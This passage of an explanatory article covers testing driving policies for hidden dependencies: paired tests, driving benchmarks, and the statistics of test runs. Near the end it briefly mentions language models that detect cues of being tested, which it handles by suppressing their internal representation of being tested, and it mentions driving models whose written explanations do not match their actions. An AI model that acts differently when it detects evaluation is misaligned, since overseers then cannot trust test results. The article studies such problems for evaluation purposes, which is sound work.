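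In Hawkins's example, an early stage of the software can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera. Rejecting an image can put the vehicle into a safe state, so the developers have decided in advance what happens when an image is unusable. If the program meets its safety requirements for only some inputs, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the wider system.

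In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They aren't all in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect through this procedure before the end of January 2027.

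According to *ADS* (2026), an entry on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, a companion regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor vehicles after release. Two amendments proposed in June relate directly to missing information. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, and the other concerns how they describe a vehicle's response to failures.

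Remote help is less settled. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested new requirements might be needed for how a vehicle performs when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Waymo's cars had a similar problem in San Francisco when responses from remote support arrived late.

### Signals that have no entry of their own

A list of inputs works well for finding direct dependencies, because the signal has its own entry. Reviewers can also use one to find an inherited dependency if the teacher is a program whose inputs somebody can list. Inherited dependencies are harder to find when the teacher is a person. Suppose the delivery robot had learned from an employee who walked beside it and pressed a button whenever the road was clear. The employee could hear an approaching car or look round a parked van, but the training records would contain only the button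 presses. Reviewers could ask what the employee was able to see and hear, but they couldn't recover what prompted each press.

Encoded dependencies can pass the whole review because the signal is inside an input that belongs on the list. A reviewer would list comma.ai's warped frames as "camera image", a chest X-ray with a drain in it as "X-ray", and a staged test of a language model as "prompt".

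Recording how each image or text was made narrows the search. An entry such as "recorded frame, warped to a new position" gives engineers a reason to suspect that the network uses the warping, but the entry can't establish whether it does.

Hawkins's stop-sign example may contain a hidden dependency. The developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones, using generative AI for rain and glare, and check random samples for relevance and accuracy. They also add difficult conditions to some images in the final verification set. If the image generator leaves a faint but regular pattern that people don't notice, the detector could learn to recognise stop signs in the generator's rain but not in real rain. Verification images from the same generator would contain the same pattern, so the detector would pass.

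## Which tests reveal a hidden dependency before release?

The most direct way to reveal a hidden dependency is a paired test, which runs the system twice with the same deployment observation, changes only the suspect signal, and checks whether the action changes. Testing can show whether a stop-sign detector relies on some pattern in software-generated rain, which can't be determined from a record that software generated the rain.

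Let $x$ be the deployment observation and $z$ the suspect signal. The test compares $\pi(x,z)$ with $\pi(x,z')$, where $z'$ is the changed signal. At the blind corner, $x$ is what the car's own sensors can detect and $z$ is the list entry for the car behind the wall. If the program brakes with the entry and holds its speed without it, the entry caused the braking, because nothing else changed.

Testers have to choose $z'$ carefully. Blanking an input can create a situation that never occurred in training, such as an empty vehicle list on a busy street, and the policy may behave oddly for that reason alone. A value from a similar run, such as the list from an empty corner, is a safer replacement. If the policy acts partly at random, both runs should use the same random numbers. If the signal is encoded in the camera image, testers have to keep everything a real road would supply and change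 only the artifact, for example by rendering one scene with and without the darkening.

A copied policy needs a different test. A student that never receives the signal acts the same way in both runs, so it passes the paired test and can still drive into the hidden car. Testers should instead run the test on the teacher, holding the student's observation fixed while they add and remove the hidden car. Each time the teacher's action changes, they have found a case the student can't copy. They can do this before training a student.

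### Removing road users one at a time

In July 2026, *Pictura* reported this test on driving policies trained in the same simulator. One policy learned from four small camera images, which the simulator draws as flat coloured shapes. The privileged policy learned from a list of nearby road users with their exact positions and speeds, including those hidden behind walls and vehicles. Each policy trained for 50 billion steps by *self-play*, in which copies of the same policy control all the road users.

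The researchers removed one nearby road user at a time, 88,000 times in all, from 16 scenes. With $o$ as the policy's observation before the removal and $o'$ as its observation afterwards, they calculated

$$\Delta V = V(o) - V(o') \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta P = P(\text{brake} \mid o) - P(\text{brake} \mid o')$$

where $V$ is the policy's own estimate of its future reward and $P(\text{brake})$ is the total probability it gives to slowing down. They plotted the size of both changes against the percentage of the road user that was hidden from the cameras. For the camera-trained policy, both changes shrank as more of the road user was hidden and reached zero when all of it was. The privileged policy still responded to road users that were completely hidden.

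The zero was guaranteed because removing something that no camera can detect leaves the images unchanged, and this policy has no memory of earlier images. It is still a useful check that the test leaks no information. The more informative result is the one for the privileged policy, although 88,000 removals from 16 scenes are much stronger evidence about those scenes than about driving in general.

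A change in braking probability may not change where the car ends up, so the researchers found recorded moments when a car was approaching a blind corner that hid an oncoming vehicle. Each policy took over from the same moment, while all other traffic followed its recorded path. Over hundreds of these takeovers, the camera-trained policy approached more slowly than the privileged one, so it was farther from the other vehicle when that vehicle came into view. After that, both policies braked about equally hard. At similar corners with nothing hidden, the privileged policy accelerated, while the camera-trained one was as cautious as before.

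So a policy that researchers trained behaves much like the invented program at the blind corner. The takeovers don't measure how often the policy would crash on a real road, because it had its full list throughout. To measure that, testers would have to delete the hidden vehicle from the list but leave it on the road.

Training from cameras alone worsened results in the simulator's own towns but improved them on new road layouts. The table also includes a second privileged policy, which had no access to other vehicles' speeds or its own exact position in the lane. The percentages are shares of vehicles per episode.

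| Measure | Privileged | Privileged, fewer inputs | Camera-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training towns: caused a collision | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Training towns: ran a red light | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Training towns: distance per infraction | 33.5 km | 27.0 km | 11.6 km |
| New layouts: caused a collision | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| New layouts: left the road | 6.7% | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| New layouts: reached the destination | 71.8% | 58.5% | 85.8% |

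The red-light violations may come from the tiny images, in which a traffic light covers only a few pixels. The new layouts use road maps and starting positions from real Waymo recordings, but the simulator redrew them as flat shapes, so no policy had to interpret a real photograph.

The researchers attribute the gains on new layouts to the image format, because roads drawn in the same shapes look alike everywhere, while numbers such as lane spacing differ between invented and real layouts. They don't credit the lack of privileged information, and the policy with the most of it did better on new layouts than the one with less.

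### The same hazard, masked and unmasked

In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when planners lose access to information about hidden road users. They inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded Waymo traffic, each starting out of sight. They set when each hazard comes into view and when it would hit a reference car that ignores it. The interval between these times is the available reaction time.

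Each planner then drove the scene twice. In the masked run, it could see only road users within its line of sight. In the unmasked run, it could see through parked cars and other obstructions but could still crash into them.

Three of the five planners use the same standard car-following formula. Of these, the baseline reacts to whatever traffic data it receives, the cautious planner aims for 30 per cent of the normal speed, and the third adds imaginary hazards near parked vehicles and crossing lanes. The other two are PDM-Closed, which proposes several paths and scores them, and LatentDriver, which is a learned model.

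The table covers 145 tests in which a search through 1,316 manoeuvres found no way for the reference car to avoid the hazard once it was in view, but found a way if the car could have detected the hazard earlier. Each cell gives the collision rate in the masked run, then in the unmasked run.

| Planner | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles | Distance in 4 seconds, pedestrian scenes without the hazard |
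|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% / 7.2% | 100% / 26.8% | 100% / 3.7% | 40.9 m |
| Cautious | 11.6% / 3.1% | 21.2% / 14.4% | 11.1% / 2.3% | 23.9 m |
| Imaginary hazards | 23.7% / 7.2% | 32.6% / 26.8% | 16.0% / 3.7% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% / 53.5% | 87.9% / 61.8% | 69.4% / 44.7% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% / 73.9% | 79.2% / 79.2% | 90.3% / 90.3% | 45.6 m |

The baseline's 100 per cent is largely a result of how the researchers chose the tests, because the reference car drives by the same formula. The contrast with the unmasked run is more useful, because a team that had tested the baseline only with transparent obstructions would have recorded a 7.2 per cent collision rate with pedestrians. The cautious planner avoided most collisions without the extra information but covered little more than half the distance.

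LatentDriver hit most of the hidden hazards in both runs, so its identical results don't show that it can handle them. Ma and colleagues think it hit them because its input covers only an area of 80 by 20 metres around the car, which can leave out a hazard in plain view. A paired test can reveal whether a signal changes the outcome, but testers still have to check whether either outcome is safe.

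A difference between the runs doesn't prove that the planner needed the hidden information either. In 56 of a separate set of 515 tests, PDM-Closed crashed only in the masked run. In 35 of those 56, the reference car still had a safe manoeuvre available after the hazard came into view, so a better reaction could have prevented the crash.

The two runs in a pair can also come to differ in more than one way once the car is moving. Some of the inserted pedestrians and cyclists start moving when the car gets close, so a planner that slows early also delays them. Ma and colleagues repeated these tests with the pedestrians and cyclists moving on a fixed timetable. In the cyclist tests where the reference car could still react in time, PDM-Closed's masked collision rate fell by 15 percentage points but was still 7.9 points above the unmasked rate.

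They also varied the reaction time while keeping the scene and the point of impact the same. These are masked collision rates with one second to react and then with three:

| Planner | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.2% / 0% | 51.5% / 8.6% | 92.5% / 0% |
| Imaginary hazards | 37.9% / 0% | 44.6% / 17.6% | 41.2% / 0% |
| PDM-Closed | 66.7% / 18.2% | 59.1% / 5.5% | 92.1% / 0% |
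| LatentDriver | 88.6% / 95.5% | 66.0% / 82.1% | 76.2% / 93.7% |

The cautious planner is left out because it always arrived too late for a fair comparison. LatentDriver did worse with more time to react. In 29 cyclist scenes, it avoided the cyclist when it had one second but hit the same cyclist when it had three. In the one-second runs it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so it had probably passed before the cyclist got there. A team that tested only short reaction times might have mistaken this for quick braking. The comparison doesn't isolate reaction time, though, because the hazard also has to move faster when the interval is shorter.

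Caution can also be mistaken for skill. On tests where a response after exposure could work, LatentDriver had a collision rate of 78.4 per cent when trained without examples of safe responses and 23.7 per cent when the same training included them. The examples also made it drive more slowly. When Ma and colleagues slowed the model trained without them until it covered the same distance, they got 57 per cent of the reduction in collision rate.

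### Changing one cue on a route

Removing a hidden object tests for one kind of signal. Fail2Drive, a benchmark that Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, tests for many others, using 100 pairs of routes and 17 types of changed scene. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's records completed 95.3 per cent of the changed routes, which shows that nearly all of them were passable.

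The clearest results come from tests that removed single items from a familiar construction site and measured the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.15 to zero. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects, fell from 100 to zero when the cones were gone and only the large warning sign remained. The obstruction was still in the lane both times. PlanT also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, possibly because the mailbox stood where a cone would normally be.

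In another pair of routes, the car ahead brakes suddenly, with working brake lights on only one. A driving model that waits for the lights would react late on the other. Gerstenecker and colleagues report only an average for the wider category, which also includes altered stop signs and animals in place of pedestrians. The four strongest models lost 7.2 per cent of their combined score in that category, compared with 53.6 per cent in scenes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The smaller loss is mildly reassuring about brake lights, but the average could hide a large failure on one type of scene.

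Some of these changes are also too broad to show which signal the model depends on. A crocodile differs from a pedestrian in height, shape, colour and gait, so if a model fails to stop for the crocodile, testers can't tell which difference mattered. Removing a single sign changes only one thing, so testers can trace a resulting failure to that sign.

### Scenes where the car should do nothing

A policy can pass every hazard test by braking all the time. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by pairing each scene in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle with a control that has the vehicle but no pedestrian. Before further training, a planner called LAW avoided a predicted collision in 96.7 per cent of checks. In the controls, it braked unnecessarily every time and made 11 per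 cent of the expected progress.

The controls mattered in training as well. When the team left them out, the ReCogDrive model learned to slow down everywhere. Its collision-free rate rose from 75.1 to 94.4 per cent, but its progress in the controls fell from 66.9 to 22.4 per cent.

Their results also confirm that relying on open-loop scores is dangerous. Training on recorded examples raised AutoVLA's open-loop collision-free rate from 26.1 to 57.9 per cent, but when the model controlled the simulated car, the share of runs in which it hit pedestrians rose from 35.6 to 74.9 per cent. Further training with the model in control reduced that share to 12.3 per cent.

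Luo and colleagues then tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian and five trials for each version. The original model passed safely in one trial, the version trained on recorded examples in four, and the version with further closed-loop training in two, although this last version had been by far the best in simulation. With so few trials, an improvement from one to four would occur by chance about one time in ten. The reversal suggests caution about choosing a model by its simulator score, but five more trials could change the order.

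A paired test also needs a control for the edit itself. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real camera frames by either erasing a pedestrian near the car's path or darkening the picture to resemble night, then gave the frames to six released driving policies. For every policy, darkening the picture moved the planned path farther, on average, than erasing the pedestrian did. A tester who had only erased pedestrians might have interpreted the resulting changes in the path as a response to people.

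Yang and colleagues also counted 787 cases in which the path planned with the pedestrian erased came within a metre of where that person would be. In only 15 of these (1.9 per cent) did the pedestrian's presence move the path clearly away. This is weak evidence of how often these policies would hit someone, because the tests were open-loop and the researchers had raised the speed reading in many scenes where the real car was standing still. To check the erasures, the team pasted similar patches onto empty road, which moved the plans by 5 to 17 per cent as much as erasing a pedestrian did.

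### How many runs are enough

Suppose one run in 100 contains a hidden hazard and the policy fails in 60 per cent of those runs. Its average failure rate is 0.6 per cent, which many teams would accept. A test of 20 randomly chosen runs would include a failure only about 11 per cent of the time. But if all 20 runs contain the hazard, the chance of seeing no failure is $0.4^{20}$, or about one in 90 million.

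A long clean record at random is weaker than it sounds. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that still fits the record at the 95 per cent confidence level:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in 300 runs therefore only puts an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. The policy above would pass all 300 random runs about one time in six. Those runs would contain only about three hidden hazards, and a policy that passes all three could still fail at up to 63 per cent of such hazards.

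The same formula applies to targeted runs. A short series can expose a large dependency but can't rule out a smaller one. It takes about 300 runs, all containing the hazard, to bring the bound near 1 per cent.

In a paired test, only the pairs whose outcomes differ are informative. If 12 of 20 pairs crash only when the signal is missing and none crash only when it is present, the probability of a split this one-sided by chance is one in 4,096. This assumes the pairs are independent, but 20 runs at one corner in the same weather are closer to one test than to 20.

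Testers should also confirm that the event they care about happened. Pal (2026), in *Patronus*, audited 36 simulated drives by a system in which a language model suggests actions and a safety program can veto some of them. Other software had already converted each suggestion into a pre-approved option, so the veto never triggered in 39,207 control steps and the drives provided no evidence about whether it worked.

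### What other tests can find

**Predicting the teacher.** A team can train one program to predict the teacher's action from deployment observations alone, and a second that also receives the suspect signal. If the second predicts much better, the teacher is using something the student won't have. At the blind corner, with one corner in ten occupied, the first program's log loss can't fall below 0.33, while the second's can reach zero. Meng, Ding and colleagues used a related idea in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) for programs that choose which medical test to order next. Their teacher receives the diagnosis and the results of tests nobody has ordered yet, and they measured how much of its ranking a program without that information could recover.

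This test needs only recordings, but it averages its results, so if one corner in 200 is occupied, the gap in log loss shrinks to about 0.03 and is easy to overlook. A weak predictor can also make visible facts seem hidden. If the simulator darkens its pictures for each hidden car, the first program will predict the teacher perfectly and the test will find nothing wrong.

**Probing internal features.** Testers can use a probe to look for the suspect signal in the policy's internal activity. Finding the signal doesn't prove that the policy uses it. Alpamayo, for example, collided with obstacles it had detected. Failing to find the signal doesn't prove that it is absent, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

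Testing in a second simulator can reveal a dependency on an artifact of the first, since that artifact may be absent from the second. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a lane-keeping program in two simulators and found that together they predicted its failures in a digital twin better than either alone. The digital twin was itself a detailed simulation of a small physical car, so the study compared simulators only with one another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends trying to reproduce failures in a second simulator to find out whether they are specific to the first.

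That advice suits a team that wants to discard false alarms, but a team looking for hidden dependencies should focus on the cases where the simulators disagree. A policy that relies on an artifact will pass in a simulator that has it and fail in one that doesn't, so dismissing the failure as a quirk of the second simulator would discard the evidence. Two simulators can also share a fault, such as letting a car brake without tilting.

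Simulated traffic can leak information as well. If a simulated driver is instructed to cut in, others may brake before it moves, and the policy under test can learn to watch them. *CaFe* (2026) describes a paired test for the simulator itself. The test repeats a run with the same random numbers but no instructions, while the road users that had instructions replay their motion from the first run. Any difference in the others' behaviour must come from the instructions.

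Developers can also **run the software silently** in real use, where it reads real inputs and records its decisions while a person stays in control. This removes every simulator artifact and reveals missing inputs at once. But it is an open-loop test, meaning the software's decisions don't affect what happens next, and comma.ai's imitation-only model had the lowest open-loop error while failing most of its lane-centre tests. The inputs also still contain traces of the person's actions, such as a slowing car or a doctor's orders, so a model that relies on them will still look competent. A better comparison uses only the moments before the person acted.

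### Who thinks of the signal?

The main objection to paired tests is that testers must suspect a signal before they can change it. The theoretical result in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) has the same limit. The paper gives a criterion for whether a learner can match an expert who sees different information, but applying it requires a diagram of what influences what, including the hidden factors.

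If a team can list the inputs that deployment won't supply, it can replace them all at once without suspecting any specific one. If the behaviour changes, the team can restore half of them and test again. When a single signal is responsible, five rounds of halving are enough to find it among 32. Replacing the full set first also catches dependencies that one-at-a-time tests miss because either of two signals is enough to maintain the behaviour, so removing just one changes nothing.

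Testers can't switch off encoded signals from a list, so they need another way to identify what a model might depend on. One option is to start from the model's own explanation. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object cited in a driving model's explanation from the images and runs the model again. This takes little effort, but the explanation may not mention the clue the model relies on, and Alpamayo's written explanations had little to do with its speed. For language models, testers can suppress the internal representation of being tested instead of listing every evaluation cue, but this may also weaken refusals.

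Reading through individual failures may work better, as it did for the radiologist who first suspected the chest drains.

Sometimes a team finds a hidden dependency because it has to replace an input. Ma and colleagues couldn't give LatentDriver the routes it had trained on, which followed each human driver's recorded path and stopped where the recording stopped. The length of the route therefore revealed how far the human would travel. With routes that continued along the map, the released model drove an average of 103 metres in eight seconds and touched other road users in 17.5 per cent of tests. After further training with the new routes, it drove an average of 71 metres and touched them in 0.4 per cent. A real navigation system would also have supplied a route that continued past the end of the recording.
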